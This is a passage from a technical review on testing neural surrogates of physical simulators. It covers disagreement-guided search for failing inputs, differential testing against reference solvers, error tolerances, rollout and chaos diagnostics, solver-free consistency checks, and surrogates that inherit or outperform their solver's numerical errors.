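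Top-K selection and SBAL gave smaller and less consistent gains in these experiments. They could not be very selective, because they chose 1,000 candidates from each pool of 5,000. A larger pool would have allowed stricter selection but taken longer to score, and scoring already added about 10% to the training time with SBAL, compared with 0.2% for OGAS.

The comparison also depended on the test set, which Cesar and colleagues drew uniformly from the input range, where hard cases are rare. On a second test set, drawn from the trained generator, OGAS clearly beat uniform sampling on average error too. They point out that this test set favours OGAS because it resembles the data OGAS trained on. The same problem arises when testers compare two surrogates on failures that a search found for only one of them, since the other may have just as many failures elsewhere.

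The loss-guided version suits testing better because the training loss measures error against the solver, not only disagreement between models. A generator that has learned from thousands of solved inputs can propose new ones that resemble those with the largest errors. Its task is easier in testing than in training, because the surrogate stays fixed and the difficult regions don't move as they do when the surrogate is improving.

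### Climbing the gradient of disagreement

For molecules, a random search wastes most of its effort. An input is the position of every atom, and moving atoms at random soon pushes two of them together or breaks a bond, which gives a structure with an enormous energy that no ordinary simulation would visit. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, looked for geometries on which a committee of interatomic potentials disagrees but which are still plausible. They start from a known geometry X, add a small displacement δ to the atoms, and adjust δ by gradient steps to maximise

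p(X_δ) · σ_F²(X_δ), where p(X_δ) ∝ exp(−Ē(X_δ)/kT)

X_δ is the displaced geometry. σ_F² is the variance of the members' predicted forces, averaged over the atoms and the three directions. Ē is the mean predicted energy, T is a temperature, and k is the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy. The factor p is the standard physical formula for how likely a state is at temperature T, so a very high-energy geometry gets a low value even if the members disagree strongly on it.

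The temperature controls how far the search can go. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, and a geometry 20 kcal/mol higher in energy than another would be about 10¹⁴ times less likely, so the search would hardly leave its starting point. For ammonia, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set kT to 20 kcal/mol, which corresponds to about 10,000 kelvin. The same energy difference then makes a geometry only 2.7 times less likely. They chose this value so that the disagreement, not the temperature, would limit the search.

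Their first test was an artificial energy surface with two valleys. All the initial training data came from one valley, so the committee predicted only one. They ran more than 100 independent repetitions, adding either geometries from the gradient search or randomly displaced training points. The random method collected more points, but its median final error was two to three times as high. The median energy of its points was about ten times as high, because many of them landed far up the surrounding slopes.

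They then trained a committee of five networks on 78 geometries of ammonia, a molecule whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of its three hydrogens. This first committee underestimated the energy needed for that motion by about 1 kcal/mol compared with DFT, the quantum-mechanical reference method. After one round of searching, which added 30 geometries, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol. None of the simulations with the first committee stayed physically sensible. After a second round, 83% did, compared with 63% for a committee trained on randomly displaced geometries. These results suggest that the first committee's disagreement helped find real failures, since training on the geometries it selected removed many of them.

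Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues found that their search explored the space of geometries less well when it used the variance of the predicted energy instead of the variance of the forces. The results also depend on which parts of the input the search can change. Moving atoms one by one rarely produces a coordinated motion, such as the rotation of a whole group around a bond. For alanine dipeptide, a small, flexible molecule that is a common test case, the team therefore searched over two rotation angles and kept the rest of the geometry fixed.

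### Steering a simulation towards uncertain states

Molecular dynamics is another way to limit the search to plausible states. It moves the atoms in tiny time steps according to the predicted forces, so each state follows from the previous one by a physical motion. An ordinary run spends nearly all its time near low-energy arrangements that the training data already cover. Several groups therefore add a bias, an extra energy term that falls as the committee's disagreement rises, which pushes the atoms gently towards states on which the models differ. The disagreement must be scaled to an energy similar in size to the physical energies, because a bias that is too weak has little effect and one that is too strong overwhelms the physical forces.

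*Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables* (Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the uncertainty as a coordinate of the system, like a distance or an angle. An established technique measures the average force that resists changes in a chosen coordinate and applies an opposite force, so that the simulation can move back and forth along it. With uncertainty as the coordinate, the simulation moves between familiar and unfamiliar states instead of only being pushed towards unfamiliar ones. The paper uses a single network and measures uncertainty by how unusual the network's internal representation of each atom is compared with the training data. The technique would also work with disagreement, but it would require running several models at every time step.

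The search started with 100 geometries of alanine dipeptide, most of them from one low-energy basin. Unbiased simulations mostly stayed in that basin, while biased ones crossed energy barriers and reached other stable shapes. Each round included one simulation at 300 kelvin and one at 500. Visited states with an uncertainty above a threshold were grouped by similarity, and one from each group was sent to the reference method.

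Biased simulations test a potential much as its users will, in long runs where each step depends on the last. However, they take longer than gradient steps, and a short run may still not reach an arrangement of atoms behind a high energy barrier.

### How these searches go wrong

The gradient search has the same duplication problem as top-K selection, because searches from different starting geometries can climb to the same peak in disagreement. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore group the resulting geometries by the average distance between matching atoms and keep one from each group. They also discard geometries with disagreement below a threshold, since a search can stop at a minor peak in a region where the models are already well trained. In the later paper, Tan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original method, say it had the drawback of producing geometries that were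 too similar or too distorted.

Including novelty in the search objective can lead the search to new kinds of input, whereas removing duplicates afterwards only saves solver runs. Han, Poorsolhjouy and Bahmani (2026), in *Neural Operator Representation of Granular Micromechanics-Based Failure Envelopes*, do this for a surrogate that predicts the loads at which granular materials such as concrete or soil break. Their score combines ensemble disagreement with how much a candidate differs from those already solved. A tester could use the same score with a fixed surrogate to look for different kinds of failure. The weight on novelty needs some care, because a candidate can differ greatly from the others and still be easy for the surrogate to predict.

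Searches can also leave the range of realistic inputs. On the Burgers problem, an unconstrained gradient search could lower the viscosity far below the training range. The models would disagree, but the front could be much narrower than the solver's grid spacing, making the comparison with the solver unreliable. Limiting each input to its training range prevents this but still allows unrealistic combinations of ordinary values, which caused the bad plans in the cube task of Tian and colleagues.

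The likelihood factor in the molecular search deals with combinations, but it relies on the committee's predicted energy, which may be wrong. If the prediction is too high for an ordinary geometry, the search will avoid that geometry and miss a real failure. If the prediction is too low, the search will collect impossible geometries, though the reference calculation will expose these. For alanine dipeptide, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded geometries with extremely high energies, for example above 200 kcal/mol, because they interfered with training. The resulting committee could not run stable simulations started in the discarded region. They argue that ordinary simulations would never go there. A tester should record such a region as a known failure and then decide whether the intended use could reach it.

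A search may also find high disagreement where the error is small, and searching harder makes this more likely. Suppose that two models' predictions at a point are independent draws from a normal distribution with the same spread for every candidate. By chance alone, about 1% of candidates will have a variance more than 6.6 times the average. In a pool of 100,000, the top 1,000 would look like a clear group of difficult inputs but would be no harder than the rest. Averaging over many grid points reduces this effect, but a search for the maximum still favours inputs whose score is too high by chance.

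Noise of this kind is a likely reason for Cesar and colleagues' uneven results on the Gray–Scott equations, which describe patterns in reacting chemicals. With their smallest network, the 99th-percentile error after disagreement-guided sampling averaged 4.89 with a standard deviation of 3.55 across three seeds, compared with 4.35 and 0.50 for loss-guided sampling. Larger ensembles improved the uncertainty estimate only slightly. Replacing disagreement with a score that also compares the ensemble's predictions with the solver's answer closed the gap. On the smoother Navier–Stokes problem, disagreement did as well as the loss or slightly better.

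A tester can reduce the effect of chance by training a few extra models not used in the search and rescoring the highest-ranked candidates with them. If the deployed surrogate's predictions still differ greatly from those of the new models, the original score was not just an accident of which models were in the committee. Rescoring requires more training runs but no solver runs. The tester still has to run the solver on the remaining candidates, because the new models may be the ones that are wrong.

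## Comparing a neural simulator with a solver run on demand

Running a surrogate and a solver on the same candidate is a form of differential testing, in which a tester gives the same inputs to two implementations of a task and examines the inputs on which their outputs differ. Programmers use this method when they have no oracle, meaning no independent source of right answers. According to *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025), climate scientists also lack an oracle for checking whether a program has correctly computed how an ocean evolves from a given state, so they rely heavily on comparisons with earlier runs and reference solutions.

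### Differential testing of compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used differential testing on C compilers, which translate C programs into machine instructions. The test system generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran the results and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, a compiler was probably at fault, and nobody had to work out the correct output by hand.

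Random characters make poor test programs because a compiler rejects them before most of its code has run. McKeeman therefore built the generator up through seven levels, from random characters to valid programs that resemble real ones. Someone testing interatomic potentials must likewise choose between randomly scattered atoms and plausible molecules.

Some differences were false alarms. The C standard leaves the result of certain operations open, such as shifting a number by more bits than it contains, so two correct compilers may give different answers. The system reran each suspicious program with a check on every arithmetic operation and discarded the program if it performed one of these operations. To hide rounding differences, the system printed only a few significant digits.

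The failing programs were 500 to 600 lines long, which made the fault hard to find. The system shortened them with 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It kept a change if the program still failed, undid it otherwise, and stopped when no further change could be kept. The result was usually a few lines long, though the process could take more than 10,000 compilations.

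DIGITAL found most of the bugs in the compilers it used for comparison, not in its own. A difference between two programs does not show which one is wrong. Testers of surrogates normally attribute the difference to the surrogate, which is reasonable when the difference is much larger than the solver's error.

### What changes when the outputs are physical fields

Two correct compilers should produce programs that print the same text, but a surrogate never reproduces its solver's output exactly, so the tester has to decide how large a difference matters. Even two correct numerical programs rarely agree to the last digit. *Clone and graft* (2015) gives the example of adding 1, −1 and 10⁻²⁰. Adding 1 and −1 first gives a total of 10⁻²⁰. Adding −1 and 10⁻²⁰ first gives −1, because the computer keeps only about 16 digits, so the total is 0. A new compiler or processor may change the order of additions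 and therefore the result.

Programmers therefore accept differences below a tolerance, which usually has an absolute part a and a relative part r. Applied to a surrogate's output û and a solver's output u, the test is

‖û − u‖ ≤ a + r‖u‖

The relative part dominates when the solution is large. The absolute part prevents false alarms when the solution has decayed almost to zero, as a viscous Burgers wave does.

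A tolerance can be loose enough to miss real faults or strict enough to raise false alarms. Choosing it after seeing the results can easily make the check look more accurate than it is. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) planted faults in numerical code for graphics processors and compared ways to detect them. The best fixed tolerance caught 52 faults, against 50 for the paper's own method, but only because the researchers chose that tolerance after seeing every correct run and every planted fault. A developer has to set the tolerance before the test, using separate runs.

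The other difference is computing time. McKeeman could run millions of tests because compiling a short program takes almost no time. One run of a three-dimensional flow solver can take hours, so a tester may have time for only a few hundred, which makes the choice of inputs much more important for simulators.

### The procedure

The comparison has seven steps:

1. Choose an input, for example the candidate with the highest disagreement in a pool.
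2. Run the surrogate and the solver on it, with the same initial state, coefficients and boundary conditions.
3. Bring both outputs to the same grid, units, numerical precision and recording times.
4. Compute the error.
5. Compare the error with a limit that was fixed in advance and lies above the solver's own error.
6. If the error exceeds the limit, record the input, both outputs and all the settings needed to repeat the run.
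7. Simplify the input a little at a time and keep each simplification that still produces a failure.

**Aligning the outputs.** In *Accelerating Simulation of Two-Phase Flows with Neural PDE Surrogates*, Poels, Minartz and colleagues (2024) trained surrogates to predict how flowing water carries an oil droplet out of a pore. The surrogates ran up to a thousand times faster than the solver, which uses an irregular mesh and advances 0.02 time units per step. To allow comparison, the researchers interpolated the solver's output to a regular grid of 96 by 64 points and kept every fifth time step.

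Mistakes in downsampling the solver's output look like surrogate failures. The Burgers solver uses 1,024 grid points and the surrogate 256, so each surrogate point corresponds to four solver points. One program might keep the first of each four values and another might average them. The average corresponds to a position 1.5 solver points further along than the first value. For a sine wave with four periods across the domain, that shift alone gives a relative L2 error of 2π × 4 × 1.5/1,024, or 3.7%. A tester who averages the solver's output for a surrogate trained on every fourth value would measure this error even if the surrogate were perfect.

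The solver's own errors can also affect the comparison. Real oil and water conserve mass, but small numerical errors made the mass drift in the solver of Poels and colleagues. They corrected the surrogate's mass after each prediction but allowed a deviation of up to 0.04% per time step. A surrogate that conserved mass exactly would have been closer to the physics but slightly further from the solver.

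Suppose a neural simulator fails when its error exceeds 10%, and the solver's own error, which a tester can estimate by running the solver on a finer grid, is at most 1%. The simulator's true error is within one percentage point of the measured difference. A difference above 11% is therefore a failure, one below 9% is a pass, and anything in between needs a more accurate solver run. *Bounded, Indeterminate, or a Bug* (2026) proposes a similar third verdict for databases, where two correct programs can add up the same column in different orders and get different sums because of rounding. If the possible rounding error is as large as the answer, a difference between the sums, however large, is not evidence of a bug.

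A tester can detect some failures without running the solver, such as when the surrogate returns infinite values or a negative density. If the solver crashes, the tester has no reference and should record the input as undecided, not as a pass.

A tester can simplify a failing input to find out which part of it causes the failure. Suppose a neural simulator fails on a Burgers input with two sine waves, a viscosity of 0.00137 and a window that sets part of the profile to zero. The tester could remove the window, then one of the waves, then round the viscosity to 0.001, running the simulator and the solver after each change. If a single wave at low viscosity still fails, the window was irrelevant and the steep front is the likely cause. Each trial needs a solver run, so with a slow solver the tester can try only a few simplifications. It also helps to check that the error stays in the same part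 of the field, since a simpler input can fail for a different reason.

### Finding the step that goes wrong

A failed rollout shows only that something went wrong during the forty steps. To find out where, the tester can compare single steps. Let u_n be the solver's state after n steps and û_n the surrogate's. One step of the surrogate is f, and one step of the solver is P. The two errors to measure are

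one-step error: d_n = f(u_n) − P(u_n)

rollout error: e_n = û_n − u_n

The one-step error starts from the solver's state each time, so earlier mistakes by the surrogate cannot affect it. It needs no new solver runs, because P(u_n) is simply the next state in the history that the solver has already computed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, connect the two by an exact identity:

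e_{n+1} = [f(u_n + e_n) − f(u_n)] + d_n

The term in brackets is the old error after the surrogate has carried it forward one step, and d_n is the new mistake.

Suppose the one-step error of the Burgers surrogate is 0.1% at every step except the twelfth, where a front forms and the error jumps to 20%. The tester should then look for other inputs with similar fronts. If the one-step error instead stays at 0.1% throughout and the rollout still fails, the cause is accumulated drift. Forty errors of 0.1% add up to at most 4% if the surrogate carries them forward unchanged, but they can reach 0.1% × (1.1⁴⁰ − 1)/0.1, or 44%, if it enlarges the existing error by 10% at each step.

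Two surrogates with similar one-step errors can have very different rollouts. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026), Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied 29 surrogates of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Those that directly output the next state amplified errors much faster than those that output a rate of change and left the time-stepping to a standard numerical formula. The researchers measured the amplification without running a rollout, using the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how one step's output responds to small changes in its input.

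The one-step error only tests states on the solver's trajectory. A drifting surrogate soon reaches other states, where its steps may be worse. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, therefore also ran the solver for one step from each of the surrogate's own states. The difference f(û_n) − P(û_n) is the surrogate's local error at that state. Over a whole rollout, this takes as many solver steps as a second full solver run, but these steps can run in parallel because the surrogate has already produced every starting state.

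The local error revealed a failure before the rollout error did. One of their surrogates, a Fourier neural operator, had the lowest rollout error over the first 100 steps, but some of its runs blew up after step 140, including 50 of the 256 runs from the worst starting state. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 runs had almost the same rollout error as the stable ones, but their local error was consistently higher. The physical system can shrink an existing error for a while, which can hide bad steps from the rollout error.

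### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, and the Lyapunov time is how long they take to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Bangera and Gupta measured it for four equations as 11, 57 (for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation), 118 and 123 surrogate steps.

Even correct simulations of such a system diverge from one another. If two solvers of this equation differ by one part in ten million, about the rounding error of a 32-bit number, the difference grows as large as the solution after about 16 Lyapunov times, or 900 steps. A surrogate's first error is much larger. If that error is 0.4% and the surrogate then follows the true equation perfectly, it will be 50% wrong after about 4.8 Lyapunov times, or 275 steps. A large pointwise error at step 500 is therefore weak evidence of a poor surrogate.

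One of Bangera and Gupta's surrogates had a one-step error of 0.4%, but within four steps its normalised error exceeded 0.5, the point at which they consider forecast skill lost. The equation itself would typically enlarge an error by only about 7% over four steps, so chaos cannot be the main cause of this early failure.

Carrying the surrogate's measured one-step errors forward with the solver's Jacobian, instead of the surrogate's, separates the error growth due to the physics from the growth the surrogate adds. The result is the error the surrogate would have if it made the same one-step errors but amplified them only as much as the physics does. The amplification ratio is the surrogate's actual error after one Lyapunov time divided by this error. On a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, one network had a ratio of 1.0 and another had a ratio of 6.4.

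They then retrained the surrogates to match the solver's Jacobian. The error fell by more than 10% in all 20 training runs with a ratio of at least 4, but in only 1 of the 34 runs with a ratio of at most 1.25. They chose these thresholds after seeing the results, though nearby thresholds gave a similar separation. The method also needs a solver that can compute derivatives, which many older codes cannot do.

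Once two correct runs have diverged, a tester has to compare statistics over many runs. Climate scientists have done this for years, because moving a model to a new computer changes its rounding and therefore the weather it simulates. *HECT* (2020) describes the usual test. Scientists run the model many times on a trusted machine from slightly different initial states, then check whether runs on the new machine fall within the spread of the trusted ones. They call this ensemble consistency testing, where the ensemble is many runs of one model rather than a committee of different models. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), this tests whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones, rather than whether they are correct.

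*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a project that used an AI agent to translate the atmospheric model NICAM from Fortran to C++, and checked the translation with both pointwise and statistical tests. The testers gave each translated routine the same inputs as the original and compared the outputs, then made short runs of the model. For the complete model, they compared sets of ten-day simulations by global statistics from the fifth day onwards. Agreement in these simulations is evidence only for the statistics they compared.

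### Extreme events that surrogates omit or invent

Li and colleagues applied a statistical test of this kind to surrogates of two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, in which a force that varies across the domain as a sine wave drives the fluid. The flow is chaotic and sometimes forms small, intense vortices. The researchers generated 256 slightly different initial states around each of 48 test states and ran both the reference solver and the surrogates from all of them, which required 12,288 reference runs.

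An extreme event is a connected region, covering at least 0.5% of the domain, where the fluid spins in one direction faster than a set threshold. The probability of an event at a given time, for a given starting state, is the share of the 256 runs that have one at that time. This probability averaged 3.6% in the reference runs, or about nine runs in 256. With 16 runs per state, more than half of the sets would contain no event at that frequency.

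A surrogate can predict the right number of events overall but in the wrong places. Li and colleagues therefore added up the overpredictions and the underpredictions separately, each as a percentage of the average frequency in the reference runs:

| Simulator | Net error | Overprediction | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver on a coarser 64 × 64 grid | −0.01% | 7.35% | 7.35% |
| U-Net that reads one past state | +0.42% | 41.31% | 40.89% |
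| PDE-Refiner | +0.44% | 36.74% | 36.30% |
| U-Net that reads four past states | −60.36% | 11.08% | 71.44% |
| U-Net that reads four past states and predicts four at once | +60.83% | 81.17% | 20.34% |

A U-Net is a common network for image-like data, and PDE-Refiner improves its prediction over several passes. The U-Net that reads one past state matches the total frequency almost perfectly, but its errors for particular starting states and times add up to more than 80% of the average frequency. The coarse solver's errors add up to about 15%, so the difficulty of the flow alone does not explain most of the surrogates' error. At step 80, the coarse solver differed from the reference by only about 1%, while the U-Net's error was 67%. Comparing the solver at two resolutions shows how long pointwise comparison remains meaningful.

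The omissions were clear for one starting state. Some of its reference runs developed an intense vortex that lasted from step 90 to step 100, while others from almost the same state did not. Ten of the eleven surrogates that Li and colleagues compared predicted no such vortex in any run of the first group. The eleventh, the U-Net that predicts four states at once, predicted one in every run of that group, but also did so about 70% of the time in the group that had none. These results come from one starting state of one flow, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

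Other summary statistics can be misleading in the same way. The U-Net that reads four past states would have passed a test that compared only the spread between runs, which was within 5% of the reference between steps 50 and 90. But the spatial patterns in which its runs differed had little in common with those of the reference runs, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no shared patterns) to 1 (the same patterns).

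### Checks that need no solver run

Some checks need no solver because they compare a surrogate with itself or with a physical law. Ocean modellers check that a simulation with a restart in the middle matches an uninterrupted one, and that rotating the domain by a quarter turn only rotates the result. *PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) provides software that applies similar checks to surrogates. For surrogates that take the length of the prediction as an input, its composition check measures the difference between, for example, one prediction of 0.2 time units and two successive predictions of 0.1. A balance check tests whether the amount of a substance changes only through flow and sources. A response check does need the solver, since it compares how a small change in the initial state affects the surrogate's output and the solver's.

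Shikhman tried the checks on a substance that drifts and spreads around a ring, for which the exact solution is known, with four deliberately faulty simulators. Values below 10⁻¹² appear as 0:

| Simulator | State error | Composition error | Balance error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen: returns its input unchanged | 7.3% | 0 | 0 | 383% |
| Runs at the wrong speed, increasingly so | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0 | 25% |
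| Spreads the substance four times too fast | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Adds substance from nowhere | 7.9% | 0 | 3.8% | 0 |

The frozen simulator passes the composition check perfectly, because it returns its input unchanged whether it is applied once or twice. It also passes a check that compares the average rate of change over two different durations, since both rates are zero. In a separate test on the heat equation, Shikhman directly measured its error in the rate of change and found it to be 100%.

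Its state error is only 7.3% because the substance has a constant background with small waves on top, and the background makes up most of the denominator of the relative error. Subtracting the average first gives a stricter measure, which raised the error of a network trained on the Burgers equation from 0.12% to 0.62%. A tester can also divide the error by how much the solver's state has changed since the start, which gives 100% for any frozen simulator.

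The composition check cannot detect errors in a surrogate that always advances by one fixed step, such as the one in the running Burgers example, because forty steps are the same as twenty steps followed by twenty more, however bad each step is. The check can also give misleading results when the data omit part of the physical state, as Shikhman notes for shallow-water data that record the water's height but not its momentum.

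Training a surrogate to pass the check did not make it more accurate. On an equation for simple drift, a penalty on composition errors cut them from 0.231% to 0.156% but raised the state error from 0.227% to 0.260%. Over a simulated time span four times as long as in training, the penalty raised the error from 0.89% to 1.03%. Across the networks trained on each equation, the correlation between composition error and this long-run error was 0.46 for drift, but only 0.09 for heat and 0.06 for Burgers.

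The composition and balance checks are still useful for screening because they run only the surrogate and can cover a whole pool. A large violation suggests a fault, provided that the law applies to the data, but passing is only weak evidence of accuracy. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, likewise found that low error on familiar inputs did not reliably predict how well surrogates performed when coefficients, boundaries, grids or rollout lengths changed.

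For some equations a stronger check is possible. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) covers electrical problems in which the program returns its answer with a certificate, which contains a voltage field that matches the prescribed values at the electrodes and a current that conserves charge exactly. A small independent checker uses both to bound the error without a reference solution. The researchers applied it to several kinds of surrogate and to conventional solvers.

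## When the reference solver is itself wrong

Every solver has some discretisation error, the difference between the exact solution of the equation and the solution computed with a finite grid spacing and finite time steps. A search for large differences between surrogate and solver can therefore find inputs on which the solver, not the surrogate, is wrong.

### Estimating the solver's own error

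On a fine enough grid, the error shrinks in a regular way as the spacing h shrinks:

E(h) ≈ C hᵖ

C depends on the problem, and the order p depends on the numerical method. Simple schemes have order 1, and many common ones have order 2. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which has language models write solvers, checked the order by rerunning each solver on finer grids and found that most reached only first order.

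The same reruns give an estimate of the error, a technique known as Richardson extrapolation. Suppose that a tester solves one Burgers input on three grids and records the highest velocity at the final time:

| Grid points | Highest velocity | Change from the previous grid | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.94000 | | 6% |
| 512 | 0.98500 | 0.04500 | 1.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.99625 | 0.01125 | 0.375% |

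The second change is a quarter of the first, so halving the spacing divides the error by four, which means p = 2. If this continues on ever finer grids, the remaining changes add up to 0.01125 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 0.00375. The exact value is then about 1, which gives the last column. In general, the error on the finer of two grids is roughly the difference between the two results divided by 2ᵖ − 1.

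Suppose the tester uses the 512-point run as the reference. A surrogate that predicts 0.995 and one that predicts 0.975 both differ from it by about 1%, but their true errors are 0.5% and 2.5%. An exact surrogate appears to have an error of 1.5%. Comparison with this reference cannot measure errors much below 1.5% or rank surrogates whose scores differ by less than that.

A reference accurate to 0.1% would need about 2,048 points with this second-order method, and about 4,096 with a first-order method that had the same error at 1,024 points. In three dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by eight and usually at least doubles the number of time steps. The second-order solver would then need about 16 times as much computation as it does at 1,024 points, and the first-order one about 256 times as much.

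Engineers usually multiply the Richardson estimate by a safety factor and report the result as a grid convergence index. The factor is 1.25 if the observed order matches the method's theoretical order, and 3 otherwise. In an example from *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, a standard finite-element package computed the electrical impedance between a heart catheter and the ground, and its results converged steadily at an observed order of 1.09. The error band computed with a factor of 1.25 missed the true value of 93.95 ohms by 0.0004 ohms, while the band with a factor of 3 contained it.

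An error estimate for one input may not hold for another. At the lowest viscosity in the running example, 0.001, a Burgers front can have a velocity drop from 1 to −1 in a domain of length 1. By the standard formula for a steady front, about three quarters of the drop happens within a distance of 0.0013, or 1.3 spacings of a 1,024-point grid. The solver can hardly represent such a front, although it is very accurate at a viscosity of 1. *PDEInvBench* (2026), a collection of solver data, therefore checks convergence separately at the smallest and largest parameter values.

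Published test data can also be too inaccurate for the errors they are used to measure. *PINNeval* (Von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) studied physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation instead of imitating a solver. The usual reference solution for its Burgers problem was accurate to about 10⁻⁵, but the best network had an error of about 10⁻⁷, so the researchers computed a new reference accurate to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. For a flow in which a heavy fluid sinks through a lighter one, they used an existing reference with an estimated error of 0.45%. Their three best set-ups had errors of 0.861%, 0.876% and 0.880% against it, and these differences are too small compared with the reference's own error to show which set-up was best.

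### Surrogates that copy their solver's errors

Testers usually score a surrogate on new output from the solver that produced its training data, so a network that reproduces the solver's errors scores better than one that predicts the true solution. In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) tested whether networks copy these errors, using the advection equation, in which a profile moves at constant speed without changing shape.

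Any profile is a sum of sine waves, and under this equation each time step multiplies each wave by a complex number, its Fourier symbol. The symbol's size determines how the wave's height changes, and its angle determines how far the wave moves. The exact solution keeps every height the same. The upwind scheme shrinks short waves. With Patel's settings, it multiplies the height of a wave with k periods on a 64-point grid by cos(πk/64) at every step, a loss of 0.1% for one period, 7.6% for eight and 29% for sixteen. The Crank–Nicolson scheme preserves the heights but moves short waves too slowly.

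Patel trained identical networks on 4,000 single steps computed with upwind, with Crank–Nicolson or exactly. Everything else was the same, including the distribution of inputs and the random seeds. To measure a network's symbol, Patel fed it one small wave at a time and compared the output with the input. These are the averages over the shorter half of the waves, for a convolutional network:

| Training data | Height factor of the solver | Height factor of the network | Lag of the solver (radians) | Lag of the network (radians) |
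|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Exact solution | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0 | 0.025 |

The upwind result alone would be ambiguous, because neural networks tend to represent short waves poorly and might shrink them regardless of the training data. That tendency can't explain the Crank–Nicolson lag. It should also largely cancel when one network's symbol is subtracted from the other's, and the remaining difference was about 99.9% of what perfect copies would give.

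Another possible explanation is that a convolutional network computes each point from its neighbours, as both schemes do, and so can easily represent the schemes but not the exact solution. To test this, Patel repeated the experiment with a Fourier neural operator, which works on the whole field at once. It learned the exact solution almost perfectly when trained on exact data, but when trained on the schemes' data, it copied the schemes as closely as the convolutional network had.

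The network trained on an upwind solver copied that solver's error, so comparing the two hid nearly all of it. The network's mean squared error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ against the solver and 0.11 against the exact solution, about 800,000 times as large. Further training on only 25 exact examples almost completely removed the upwind error from the network's symbol. It also reduced the error against the exact solution, though never below 0.0035, the limit of what this convolutional network could represent.

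The test was severe because Patel's inputs contained waves of all lengths in roughly equal strength, and the schemes are least accurate for short waves. On the Burgers equation, networks trained on two finite-difference solvers were 5 and 27 times closer to their own solver than to a more accurate one, measured by the strength of short waves in the outputs after one prediction step. In long rollouts, however, all the networks smoothed the solution so much that the differences between the solvers disappeared.

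Interatomic potentials can also learn numerical errors from their reference data. Loose precision settings make DFT calculations faster but less accurate. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) found that similar arrangements of atoms have similar errors at low precision, so the errors distort the energy surface smoothly instead of acting like random noise. A network cannot separate a smooth distortion from the physics. The force errors were symmetric around zero, which makes them less harmful, but the energy errors were not symmetric.

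### Surrogates that do better than their solver

A surrogate can also be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) measure the errors of both against a more accurate solver and divide the surrogate's error by the training solver's. A ratio below 1 means the surrogate is more accurate than the training solver.

In their Burgers experiment, the solvers had to solve a nonlinear equation at every time step by repeated approximation. The reference solver repeated the approximation until the answer settled, while the training solver stopped after one round, which made fronts move at the wrong speed. Koehler and Thuerey trained a U-Net only on the first, smooth part of each history, before any front had formed, and then ran it on through the fronts. They repeated this with training solvers that did more rounds:

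| Rounds per step in the training solver | Ratio after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.84 |

The advantage was at most 15%, lasted a few steps and disappeared when the training solver was more accurate. It was larger in some advection experiments, where a small Fourier neural operator reached a ratio of 0.59 after ten steps.

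These results seem to contradict Patel's, probably because the training data differed. Koehler and Thuerey fitted a very simple linear model to an inaccurate advection solver and tested it on a wave with five periods. The ratio was 0.57 when the training data contained only the longest wave, 1.00 when they contained waves of one to seven periods, and 2.30 with one to twenty. The solver's errors are small on long waves, so a model trained on these learns a nearly correct rule and applies it to shorter waves. Patel's training data included the short waves, with the solver's errors on them.

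Larger models can also do better than their solver on some inputs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network, PDEformer-2, on 40 terabytes of solutions to many different two-dimensional equations. Much of the data came from Dedalus, a solver that represents fields as sums of waves or similar functions. Dedalus is occasionally unstable, and a small fraction of the training solutions contained unphysical oscillations. Ye and colleagues solved some of these equations again with FEniCSx, a finite-element package. In the case they show, the network's prediction agreed with FEniCSx and had none of Dedalus's oscillations.

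On other equations, Dedalus returned no valid numbers, so these cases were never in the training data. The network's predictions for them, when compared with FEniCSx solutions, were occasionally reasonable but often poor, especially where sharp fronts formed. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the network is more accurate than Dedalus.

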